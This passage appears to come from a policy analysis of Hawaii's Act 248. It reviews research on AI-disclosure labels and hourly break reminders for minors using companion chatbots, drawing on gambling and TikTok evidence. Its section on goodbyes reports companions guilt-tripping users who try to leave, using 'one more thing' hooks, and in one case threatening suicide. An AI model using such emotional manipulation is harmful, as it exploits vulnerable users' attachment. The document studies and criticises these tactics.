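Three hours would not have brought real uniformity either. California and New York already differed on who should get a notice and whether it should mention a break, and both passed new laws within nine months of the Senate hearing. A state that copies other states' rules may find that they have changed before its own law is a year old.

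A better argument for leaving the interval at three hours, which Google did not make, is that Hawaii's rule could affect users in other states. A company with a national product will often apply the strictest state's rule everywhere because that is simpler than tracking its users. Hawaii has fewer than 1.5 million residents, and it is fair to ask whether its legislature should in effect decide how often a teenager in Ohio sees a pop-up. But the company would be making that choice itself, to save effort, and a brief message is a small imposition on the teenager.

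The argument for a shorter interval is that a child who starts chatting after dinner on a school day may have to go to bed before three hours have passed. A three-hour rule therefore mostly affects weekends, holidays and nights when a child is already up too late. With an hourly rule, the first reminder arrives while the child still has time to do something else that evening.

Reminders can also be too frequent. A message that appears every ten minutes would annoy people until they dismissed it without reading, and an hourly one may have the same problem to a lesser degree. Finding the best interval takes research, and Hawaii's lawmakers cited none either time they changed the number. One hour and three hours are both reasonable guesses, but the committees defended three hours by pointing to two states that had no evidence for it either.

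If researchers could compare how long minors chat in states with different intervals, the results could help answer the question. Hawaii may be a poor place to study this because operators there can choose the label instead, and if most do, few children will see an hourly reminder.

Congress could replace all of these intervals with one, but Levy reported in October that it was doing little to regulate AI. If a federal law set a three-hour minimum and let states go further, Hawaii's hourly reminder would stay in place, and users there who see only a label would get periodic notices for the first time. If the law overrode state rules, operators using timed notices in Hawaii could go back to the interval Google had asked for.

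## What research shows about telling people they are talking with AI

Telling users that a companion chatbot is AI might correct a false belief that it is human, weaken their attachment to it, or prevent harm in a crisis. Studies suggest that most people take in such a notice, but there is little evidence that it weakens attachment and almost none on whether it prevents harm in a crisis. A literature search found no trial of repeated reminders in real companion chats, so the effect of Act 248's timed notices must mostly be inferred.

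### Correcting a false belief

People who see an AI label during a chat usually remember it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers had people discuss a policy with a chatbot, and 97.8% of those who were shown an AI label correctly recalled it afterward.

Recall was worse in an experiment where people only read text. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, gave adults relationship advice and told them that a human had written it, that AI had, or nothing at all. At the end, 288 of the 931 participants could not correctly recall what, if anything, they had been told. The final sample, which excluded them, had 268 people in the AI group, 218 in the human group and 155 in the group that was told nothing. If the groups began at about the same size, roughly one in seven people in the AI group failed to recall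 correctly, compared with half of those who were told nothing.

In a second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an icon, such as a robot for AI. Even so, 103 of 616 participants failed the recall check. This is the closest evidence on Act 248's permanent-label option, and it suggests that some people may not take in a label even when it stays on the screen. But these participants read for about eleven minutes, while a teenager may see the same label for months and could either become familiar with it or stop noticing it.

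Most adults who use AI companions already seem to know they are talking with AI, so a label would not correct a false belief for them. Kokal (2026) interviewed Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, for *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* She said most people who log on to ChatGPT or the companion app Replika know they are talking to an AI, but may still feel it is "a bit sentient".

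Minors may be more prone than adults to believe that a chatbot cares about them. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, cite research in which young adolescents, particularly those under 15, sometimes described chatbots as friends similar to their human ones. They also found signs that young people were unsure whether AI has real feelings. The Hawaii State Department of Education told legislators that minors may be too immature to tell simulated empathy from real empathy, and it supported keeping students under 18 off companion chatbots. A label that reads "You are chatting with AI" does little to correct the belief that the chatbot cares if the child already knows it is AI.

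### How a label changes the way a reply feels

People tend to find a reply less caring when they think AI wrote it. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants received replies about emotional situations in their own lives. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told participants that humans had written some of them. Participants rated the replies they were told came from humans as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasized shared feeling and care, the kind AI companions specialize in.

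In an earlier experiment, replies from Bing Chat, a system several generations old, made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people gave lower ratings when they believed a reply came from AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when both were accurately labeled.

Festor and colleagues found a weaker effect. In their first experiment, with a final sample of 641, the label had no significant effect on perceived quality or on any of three kinds of empathy. In the second, with 500 people and the more prominent label, advice labeled as AI scored 3.60 out of 5 for quality, against 3.91 for advice labeled as human. It also scored lower for seeming to share the reader's feelings, but not significantly lower for understanding them or for wanting to help. Who actually wrote the advice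 affected quality ratings about twice as much as the label did, and people preferred the advice that AI had written. However, the participants were judging advice to an imaginary friend and may not have needed any comfort themselves.

People still find comfort in AI when they know it is AI. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between a human reply and an AI reply, both honestly labeled. In four studies, participants tended to choose the human, but when they chose AI, they rated its replies higher and felt more heard.

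The label seems to matter less in live conversation. In the policy experiment, any effect on how warmly people felt toward the chatbot was smaller than 5.2 points on a 100-point scale. The label didn't make the chatbot less persuasive, but a notice that it was trying to persuade them did. Participants probably already knew they were talking to a chatbot, so only the second notice gave them new information. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* also describes a study of 25-minute conversations in which people benefited from opening up, whether they believed their partner was AI or human.

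Averages like these can hide very different reactions. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a chatbot for coping with stress, one user found it annoying simply because it was a chatbot. Another could tell it was a bot but felt it was "trying to be understanding".

None of these experiments measured attachment. A boy can rate a companion's reply slightly lower for empathy and still come back every night. It's also unclear whether a lower rating is a good result. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites research by De Freitas and colleagues in which AI companions relieved loneliness about as much as another person did, partly because users felt heard. A notice that makes lonely people feel less heard may reduce that relief.

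### Attachment among people who already know

Many users of AI companions become attached to them even though they know they are software. Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, studied Replika users' accounts of their own use. Laestadius told Kokal that these users formed lasting friendships and romances while "fully aware" of what Replika was.

*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that forum users gave their conversations with AI emotional significance despite knowing that it was artificial. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) classed 4,432 posts about Character.AI, about a fifth of those it studied, as showing emotional attachment. One user wrote of "my addiction to C.ai", which suggests that this user also knew it was artificial.

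People who post about their chatbots are not typical users, so that fifth does not estimate how many users are attached. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about a study of Replika users' mental health posts on Reddit, apparently the one by Laestadius and Campos-Castillo. The study shows what dependence can look like, but not how common it is or whether the chatbot caused it.

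These studies also lack a comparison group. People became attached despite knowing they were talking with AI, but the studies can't show whether the same people would have become more attached without knowing. They don't show how hourly reminders affect people who already know, either.

People who see a companion chatbot as more human-like may be more affected by it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which such people tended to be more attached to their companion. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared Replika with word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial assigned 183 people to one or the other for 21 days, and the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. But users who wanted social connection saw the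 chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

A notice that made a companion chatbot seem less human might therefore make such users less attached to it. Neither study tested that, and loneliness could lead people both to see a chatbot as human-like and to become attached to it.

Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance described a similar problem to Hawaii's legislators. He wrote that "AI survivors" consistently report that disclosures help them understand logically that a chatbot isn't sentient, but they still feel intuitively that it is an emotional partner. By "AI survivors" he seems to have meant people harmed by these relationships. Tobin did not say how many people had reported this, but it fits the studies of online posts. It is also a better argument than his other claim, that disclosures are easy to ignore,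 because it applies even to a teenager who reads every notice.

### The argument that reminders can do harm

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argued against mandatory reminders in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes the paper, and Campos-Castillo explained it further to Higley (2026) in *Ask the expert*.

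The researchers start from the finding that attached users already know their companion isn't human, so a reminder gives them no new information. They warn that it could also strengthen the attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding in someone, human or not, tends to increase closeness. A reminder that the listener is a machine may therefore lead people to confide more, and to share secrets with a company that doesn't have a therapist's duty of confidentiality.

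They also worry that reminders could cause distress, citing research on a "bittersweet paradox" in which people get real comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't a person. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) who felt there was no one else to turn to described a similar feeling: "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI". A reminder could make someone in that position lonelier.

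In the most extreme case, they fear that a user who learns that the companion can't be reached in this reality may attempt suicide to join it. Campos-Castillo said that a young person who died by suicide had expressed a wish to join the chatbot in a final message. She also mentioned two teenagers who died after regularly talking with chatbots. Both had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. Campos-Castillo acknowledged that it is unclear whether that interest led to the chatbot use or whether other troubles led to both.

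The argument that reminders could cause distress is stronger than the argument that they could lead people to confide more. People may well confide in chatbots because they aren't human, but someone who already knows this won't necessarily confide more after another reminder. A reminder can affect such a person only by making them think about what they already know. That could make a lonely user sadder, as the researchers fear, but it could equally make an absorbed user step back, as lawmakers hope.

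The argument that reminders could contribute to suicide rests on a few deaths, and none of the published details suggest that a reminder played a part. Laestadius also pointed to Replika users who felt suicidal after their chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion. Their experience is relevant, but a chatbot suddenly turning cold is very different from a notice the user has seen every day since signing up.

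No one seems to have published a direct reply to the paper, but others have recommended what it warns against. According to Kokal, an expert panel of the American Psychological Association (APA) encouraged developers to build in such notifications. Hawaii's Office of Wellness and Resilience relied on the panel's advisory when it told legislators that the bill's disclosure rule was "evidence-based". The office cited no experiment, and the studies above only weakly support that description. It also quoted the advisory's warning that for some young people these tools may be "their only private or psychologically safe outlet". Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most about the same group.

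The two researchers object to reminders that arrive regardless of what the user is talking about, and they want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them. But Laestadius also told Kokal that a chatbot should never lie about what it is and that companies should not be allowed to market one ambiguously.

Act 248's timed-notice option gives operators little room to delay a reminder. Suppose a 16-year-old's reminder is due by 9:00, and at 8:58 she starts writing about wanting to hurt herself. The operator could have sent the reminder at 8:30, but the Act has no exception that lets it wait until 9:15. A permanent label avoids this timing problem, although it keeps showing users a fact they may find painful.

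### Evidence from 11- to 15-year-olds

Kim and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment for known minors. They recruited 284 parent-child pairs in the United States, with children aged 11 to 15. Each child read two short conversations in which a chatbot comforted a student whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot was warm and made promises such as "I've got your back". In the other, it kept an informational tone and mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings.

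The children rated the second chatbot lower for emotional closeness, at 2.83 out of 5 compared with 3.62 for the warm one. They also found it less human and less trustworthy. About two-thirds of those who expressed a preference chose the warm chatbot, and 14% chose the other. Those who preferred the warm one tended to have worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the other.

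The researchers went beyond their evidence when they concluded that chatbots for young people should say they are not human and repeat this over time. The cooler chatbot mentioned its lack of feelings only once, so the study did not test repetition. Its replies also differed from the warm chatbot's in almost every line, so tone could account for the whole result. The children were also reading someone else's conversation, not talking to a companion they had known for a year.

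The children's average helpfulness ratings for the two chatbots were 4.29 and 3.88. This gap was wider than the one for trust, which the researchers counted as a real difference. But the helpfulness gap narrowly missed statistical significance, and they reported that the children found both chatbots similarly helpful. A near miss is weak evidence that there was no difference, so it does little to show that honesty barely affects how helpful a chatbot seems.

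*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers who rely too much on AI companions, advises developers to keep responses warm while being honest that the system isn't human. An experiment could test that advice by comparing a warm chatbot with an identical one that adds a sentence saying it isn't human. Kim and colleagues suggest that future work separate such elements.

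The table shows how much the conditions studied in each line of research differ from the situation the Act regulates, in which a minor has a long relationship with an AI companion that displays notices.

| Research | Minors? | Live conversation? | Lasting relationship? | Tested a notice on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues | No | No, replies to a described situation | No | Yes |
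| Festor and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No, combined with a cooler tone |
| 21-day Replika trial | No | Yes | Three weeks | No |
| Studies of online posts | Ages mostly unknown | Yes | Often | No |

The adult findings probably apply best to whether teenagers notice and remember a label, at least if they read well. They apply much less well to teenagers' feelings. Adults rating a single reply have no history with its author, while a girl who has talked to the same character every night since seventh grade has what she sees as plenty of evidence that it cares about her. Current systems also write more convincingly than Bing Chat or GPT-4, the model in the experiments by Festor and colleagues, so a label now has to counteract a stronger impression.

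### Notices in a crisis

The literature search found no study that tests an AI label on people who are suicidal or in acute distress. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an experiment that tested companion apps' replies instead. Researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five apps, and more than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky, though newer systems may do better. A label can't fix a dangerous reply. At most, it could make the user trust the reply less or look for a person instead.

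The State Council on Mental Health called disclosure an important safeguard, though it had warned that a young person in distress may stop caring whether a machine or a person is answering. The council had submitted testimony for a hearing on 18 March, where the Hawaii State Department of Education (2026) also testified. The council accepted that mental health chatbots may give limited help with mild or moderate distress, but said their performance in a crisis was uneven and possibly unsafe.

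The council's warning weakens its case for disclosure, because a label will probably do little for a suicidal 15-year-old who no longer cares whether a human is there. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo instead expect that a suicidal teenager will care a great deal and that the reminder will hurt him. Both could be true of different teenagers, or of the same teenager at different times. In either case, his safety depends much more on what the companion tells him to do next than on the disclosure.

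Ordinary trials are unlikely to show whether reminders harm people in crisis, because crises are rare among users. The Transparency Coalition gave legislators figures from OpenAI showing that 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a trial of 183 people, like the Replika trial, would probably include no such users. The share may be higher among users of companion chatbots, but a reminder could still look harmless on average while hurting the few people most at risk.

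Laestadius told Kokal that ethical approval for such research is also hard to get, and that the chatbot companies hold the data that could answer the question. Laestadius wants the companies to share that data with researchers and to commit in advance to publishing the results, whatever they are.

An operator could run a useful experiment under Act 248 by randomly assigning known minors to a permanent label or to timed notices, then comparing how long they chat and how often they need a crisis referral. The timed notices also tell users to take a break, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of that advice from the effect of the reminder that they are talking with AI. To isolate the reminder's effect, the operator could show everyone the permanent label and give some users an hourly AI reminder that doesn't mention a break.

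## What research shows about break reminders

Hourly break reminders can protect minors only if long sessions do some harm, the reminders end some of those sessions, and the users don't come straight back. Researchers have found that heavy chatbot users tend to be worse off, but haven't shown that the time spent is the cause. Nobody seems to have published a test of hourly break reminders in a companion chatbot. The nearest evidence, mostly from online gambling, suggests that messages people can dismiss stop very few of them and that long enforced pauses are more effective.

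### Whether long sessions do harm

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the main trial on chatbot use and wellbeing. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, but did not randomize how long people talked.

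Participants who talked longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialized less with other people, and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more compulsive use. The link was strongest for dependence (a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness). The researchers adjusted for participants' earlier scores, but that doesn't establish what caused the difference. For example, a man whose relationship breaks down in the second week may talk to the chatbot more and also end the month lonelier, and adjusting for his earlier scores would not account for the breakup.

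The random assignments show that a chatbot's design affects how long people use it. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.16. Design also seems to matter apart from time spent, since at a given amount of use, people in both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, although these advantages faded among heavier users.

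The trial had no group that went without a chatbot. The smaller Replika trial did include one and found no overall effect on loneliness. The MIT Media Lab warned that not all of its findings show cause and effect, and that users of other chatbots may have different experiences.

The trial's main weakness for judging Hawaii's rule is that participants talked with the chatbot for only 5.32 minutes a day on average, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. The trial is therefore very weak evidence about what happens in the second or third hour of a conversation. Participants were also about 40 years old on average, and most had never used a companion chatbot.

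A later field experiment supports the legislature's concern that simulated relationships keep people talking. According to *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), giving an AI service a relational persona increased the number of sessions by about 7% and total session time by about 11%. These results don't show that the extra time was harmful. Much of the increase in time came from extra sessions, and an hourly timer doesn't affect users who return more often for twenty minutes at a time.

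### How often a reminder would appear

None of these studies measured how long minors' sessions with companions last, so they don't show how many minors would ever see an hourly reminder. Daily totals aren't enough to work this out, because a minor who talks for two hours in one sitting should get two reminders but may get none if those two hours are spread over six sittings.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) write in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that many companion apps have session lengths that rival those of gaming platforms. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with assistants like ChatGPT. We can't tell from either claim what share of sessions last an hour.

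In *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, Auer and Griffiths (2015) found that only about 1.4% of sessions on one online gambling site reached 1,000 consecutive slot games, which takes roughly an hour. If companion chats follow a similar pattern, few sessions would trigger a reminder, though they would probably include the ones that worried lawmakers most.

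The answer also depends on how a session's end is defined. The persona experiment started a new session after 30 minutes of inactivity, while gambling researchers often use 15 minutes. Act 248 sets no inactivity cutoff. Companies have the logs and could easily publish the share of minors' sessions that pass one hour and three hours under several cutoffs.

### Reminders in chatbots

OpenAI began showing break prompts in ChatGPT in August 2025. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) quoted the company's promise of "gentle reminders during long sessions to encourage breaks", which it would keep adjusting. OpenAI does not appear to have published any results. It also said that it measures success by return visits rather than session length. By that measure, a user who takes a break and comes back is a success, but it matters for a child's evening whether she comes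 back two minutes later or the next day.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) also suggests that AI companions could propose breaks, remind users to contact other people, or slow down intense exchanges. These design ideas come from a study of how relationships with AI companions develop, but the study did not test them.

The closest test inside a chatbot used warnings about the chatbot's replies, not break reminders. In *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), 45 adults used a browser tool that flagged possible problems in replies from ChatGPT and Claude, such as flattery or a claim to have feelings. The tool recorded conversations for a week without showing flags, then showed flags for a week. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, but the researchers found that this did not necessarily lead to a discernible change in behavior.

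One participant did report a change after noticing the flattery: "I stopped putting so much emotion into my responses and prompts." But the study paid participants to rate the flags, so they had more reason to read them than a teenager has to read an hourly message. If awareness did not reliably change behavior even then, an operator can't assume that a child who reads a break reminder will act on it.

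### TikTok's one-hour prompt

The most relevant figures on minors come from Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok, which set a default prompt for teenagers at 60 minutes of use per day. According to the complaint, as reported in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the prompt reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day in the company's own experiment, a fall of about 1.4%.

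The complaint also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the feature cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reported that, according to internal documents, TikTok measured the feature's success by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". State lawyers chose which documents to quote, so the quotes may not give a full account. The figures are still informative because TikTok had no obvious reason to understate the effect in its own test.

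TikTok's prompt should have reached more teenagers than Hawaii's reminder would, because it counted all of a day's use rather than only a continuous conversation. An average could also hide a few teenagers who stopped much earlier. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect a message after an hour to change how teenagers spend their evenings. It also illustrates a conflict of interest, because AI companion companies that earn more from longer use will design their own break reminders.

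### Messages and enforced pauses in online gambling

Gambling researchers have tested interruptions on a much larger scale, with people who find it hard to stop. Their evidence has limits here because gamblers are adults who may be trying to win back money. But some gambling sites interrupt people after about an hour of continuous play, as Hawaii's timed-notice option does with conversations.

Auer and Griffiths studied a message that a gambling site showed players after 1,000 consecutive slot games. Players could dismiss it and continue with one click. The original message only gave the number of games played and asked whether they wanted to continue. The site later added that few people play that long, that the chance of winning does not rise over a session, and that taking a break often helps. The researchers compared sessions from the three months before the change with those from the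 three months after.

Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, tested enforced breaks at Norway's state gambling operator, which blocked play after about 60 minutes of continuous gambling. They randomly assigned 21,129 players to breaks of different lengths and recorded how soon each bet again after the break.

In *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, Auer and Griffiths (2022) studied British casino sites that introduced a harsher measure, locking players out for an hour after their tenth deposit in a day. The researchers compared the 27 days before the change with the 27 days after.

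| Interruption | Trigger | Forced pause | What players did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple message | 1,000 slot games, about an hour | None | 0.67% of sessions ended at once |
| Message with added facts and advice | 1,000 slot games, about an hour | None | About 1.4% of sessions ended at once |
| Norwegian standard break | About 60 minutes of play | 90 seconds | Typical player bet again 0.5 minutes after the pause ended |
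| Norwegian medium break | About 60 minutes of play | 5 minutes | Typical player bet again after a further 1.6 minutes |
| Norwegian long break | About 60 minutes of play | 15 minutes | Typical player bet again after a further 6.5 minutes |
| British lockout | Tenth deposit in a day | 60 minutes | 55% bet again that day, compared with 99.9% before the change |

The more effective message doubled the share of sessions that ended, but more than 98% of sessions still continued. Hawaii's required wording falls between the two versions. Like the fuller message, it suggests a break, but it doesn't have to give a reason or tell teenagers how their use compares with other people's.

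Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues (2021) reported more favorable results in their review, *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*. They combined 18 studies and found an average effect on behavior of about half a standard deviation, which they called moderate. The effects were short-term and varied widely between studies. Many of the studies also measured something other than stopping, such as how much people bet or whether they kept to a limit.

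Standardized effects can also make a small change look large. The rise from 0.67% to about 1.4% of sessions equals 0.42 on a similar scale, not far below the review's average, but only about one more session in 140 ended. The share of children who stop is a more useful measure for a law meant to get them to take breaks.

In studies that Auer and Griffiths describe, pop-up messages helped gamblers keep to spending limits they had set in advance. This result is more encouraging for the Act's screen-time tools. A reminder may work better when a teenager chose the time limit herself than when she never asked for one.

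### Whether people come back

In the Norwegian data, half of the time players returned less than a minute after a 90-second break ended. The typical result understates the effect of the 15-minute break, because a quarter of the time players stayed away for about 40 minutes or more after it ended. Longer breaks did not change how much players bet once they returned.

Every player in that experiment got some enforced break, so it can't show how a 90-second pause compares with no pause. A message that doesn't block anything presumably has less effect than any of those enforced breaks. Adding a logout button to the break screen lengthened the time away by 24%, which is only a few seconds on a base of half a minute.

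A follow-up study, *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023), found that more players logged out when the break was longer. Most of the benefit faded after the operator went back to 90-second breaks. Only players who had received more than nine of the 15-minute breaks kept part of the benefit. About 97% of players in every group were still gambling on the site afterward, so longer breaks did not cause the loss of customers that an operator would probably worry about most.

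The British lockout had a much larger effect on the same day, though part of it was automatic, since a player who made a tenth deposit at 11:30 pm could not bet again before midnight. The lockout does not seem to have changed players' habits, because 71% of players bet the next day, compared with 66% before the change.

Breaks may also make people want to continue. Hopfgartner and colleagues describe a laboratory study of 141 students who played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes. Students reported the most craving after an eight-minute break, less after a three-minute break, and the least with no break. They weren't playing for real money, and the large Norwegian experiment found no increase in betting after longer breaks. But a teenager interrupted in the middle of a story may feel a similar craving.

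An enforced pause would be a bigger step in an AI companion than on a gambling site. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) considered long waits for each reply but rejected them as disproportionate and possibly punitive. However, they were designing writing tools, and they accepted that such delays may suit a product meant to discourage further use. Unlike a lockout on a slot machine, a lockout on a companion could cut off a 15-year-old who has just started to describe thoughts of suicide, so it would need an exception for crises.

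### Getting used to the message

A reminder that works at first may become less effective with repetition. Elangovan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people pay less attention to privacy and security warnings that are repetitive or poorly explained. They designed their flags to be specific partly for that reason. Act 248 allows an operator to use the same sentence every hour for years.

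The gambling data fit this concern but do not prove it. Of the players who stopped at the simple message, 83% ignored it in at least one other session, compared with 71% for the fuller message. The figures don't show whether players ignored the message before or after the session in which they stopped, so their attention to it may not have declined. They may have wanted to stop in one session and not in another.

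Many of the Norwegian players were already familiar with the 90-second break before the experiment. During its five weeks, a quarter of them had at least eight breaks, and one had 306. Their quick return to play may be a fair guide to how teenagers would treat an hourly reminder after a few months, but a poor guide to how they would treat it in the first week.

### What happens when the user says goodbye

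Unlike a slot machine, an AI companion can work against a break reminder by asking why the user is leaving. De Freitas and colleagues found that companions often do this. They tested six popular apps by having an AI model play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two researchers then classified the replies.

In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies to farewells used emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer or hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, used none of these tactics in 200 farewells.

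The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed another 16 seconds. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed 98 seconds. All five tactics in the experiment kept people longer than the neutral farewell.

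The paper's summary reports that manipulation raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That multiple is large partly because people who got a neutral reply hardly stayed at all. An extra 82 seconds is a short time, and three-quarters of a sample of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave. The experiment also ended the chat after ten more minutes, so it could not show whether a companion that repeatedly tries to keep someone can do so for an hour.

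The results are still worrying for break reminders. Some people stayed out of curiosity and others wrote back out of annoyance or politeness, not because they were enjoying themselves. In another experiment, the hook about having one more thing to say worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it did not depend on a long relationship. The most effective tactic may also be the one that attracts the fewest complaints. When people judged the replies in a later study, that hook made them no more likely than a neutral goodbye to say they would quit the app or complain about it.

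Young adults have described stronger pressure from AI companions in long relationships. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had romantic relationships with AI companions when they were 18 to 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. Their companions kept coaxing them to continue, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. Because the researchers recruited people partly through online forums, the study can't show how often companions behave this way.

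This evidence suggests that Act 248's ban on discouraging known minors from leaving could matter more than the break reminder. The reminder gives a child a reason to say goodbye once an hour, but it may have no effect if the AI companion replies that it has a secret to share.

### One hour or three

No study compares a one-hour reminder with the three-hour one Google prefers. The gambling studies that Auer and Griffiths reviewed tested only intervals shorter than three hours. In one, a message after 60 minutes worked better than one after 15, 30 or 45. In another, players were no more likely to stop after a message at 30 minutes than after one at 60. These results give some support for reminding people after an hour rather than sooner.

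If each reminder is equally effective, hourly reminders would save more time than reminders every three hours. Suppose 1,000 conversations would each last three and a half hours without interruption, and each reminder ends 1.4% of those still going, the same rate as the better gambling message. A three-hour rule would end 14 conversations half an hour early, saving seven hours in total. An hourly rule would end about 41, many of them much earlier, and save roughly 60 hours.

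That is a big advantage for the hourly rule, but it would still save less than 2% of the 3,500 hours those 1,000 conversations would have lasted. The calculation also generously assumes that nobody returns and that the third reminder works as well as the first. But the hourly rule's advantage grows if many conversations end before the third hour.

The negotiators therefore probably chose the better of the two numbers, but whether the reminder interrupts the conversation matters more. In the gambling studies, a longer enforced pause made a clear difference. Hawaii's rule requires no pause, so a reasonable guess is that it will end a small share of long conversations and leave most unchanged. That may still be worthwhile, since the message is easy to add and even a small share would include many teenagers.

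### What a decisive trial would measure

A good trial would randomly assign users known to be minors, with their parents' consent, to no break reminder, a reminder every hour, a reminder every three hours, or an hourly reminder with an enforced pause of five or fifteen minutes. Everyone would see the same permanent AI label, so that only the breaks differed. Leaving one group without reminders would be lawful in Hawaii but not in California.

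The trial should mainly measure total time, rather than the number of children who close the app when the message appears. The researchers would need to record how soon each child returned and whether they moved to another companion or to TikTok. An operator's logs don't cover other apps, so the trial would need screen-time data from the child's phone. It should also measure sleep, loneliness, emotional dependence and time with friends, because a reminder that cuts chatting by ten minutes has not helped much if the child spends those minutes on something worse.

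The trial should last at least several months, long enough for the message to become familiar. It would need thousands of long sessions in each group, since a smaller trial could easily miss an effect of around 1%. The companion should respond to goodbyes in the same neutral way in every group. A second experiment could vary those responses among consenting adults, because no operator in Hawaii could lawfully test manipulative farewells on children.

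## Building the notices into a product

The notices in Act 248 take little software to build. The permanent label is one line of text in the chat window, and the timed notices need a clock and two short messages. Most of the work lies in finding out which users are minors and in covering every place where a conversation can continue. A product team could proceed in this order:

1. Check the product against the Act's definition of an AI companion.
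2. Decide whether the user is in Hawaii.
3. Gather what the company already knows about the user's age.
4. Choose the permanent label, the timed notices or both for known minors.
5. Show the AI notice to every known minor, and to everyone else if the companion could pass for a human.
6. Run the hourly clock for known minors who get timed notices.
7. Keep records showing that the notices appeared.

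An update can bring a product under the Act, for example by adding a "friend mode" to a general assistant. Before any release that changes memory, personality or notifications, the team should check again whether the Act applies and keep a dated note of the reasons for its conclusion.

The Act doesn't define which users count as being in Hawaii. Its stated purpose is to protect the state's consumers, who arguably include a Honolulu teenager on holiday in Oregon. An IP address gives only a rough location, and a VPN can disguise it. GPS is more precise, but using it means collecting a lot of sensitive data just to decide whether to show a notice. A company could treat an account as being in Hawaii if either the billing address or recent IP addresses point there, but showing the notices to everyone in the country would be simpler.

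### Age signals and their errors

Act 248 does not require age checks, but a company has to act on what it knows about users' ages, so the team needs to list every source of that information in its systems.

The cheapest way to learn a user's age is to ask for a birth date at sign-up. This identifies only the minors who answer truthfully. Hwb, the Welsh government's education platform, warned that Character.AI users enter their own date of birth and can easily give a false one.

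Some companies also predict age from behavior. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may look at general topics of conversation, the times of day when someone uses the account, patterns of use and how long the account has existed. The prediction can override a birth date, and it can move an account into the teen version long after its owner began using the adult one. OpenAI conceded that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. For example, a system may mistake a mother who asks for algebra help every afternoon for a teenager.

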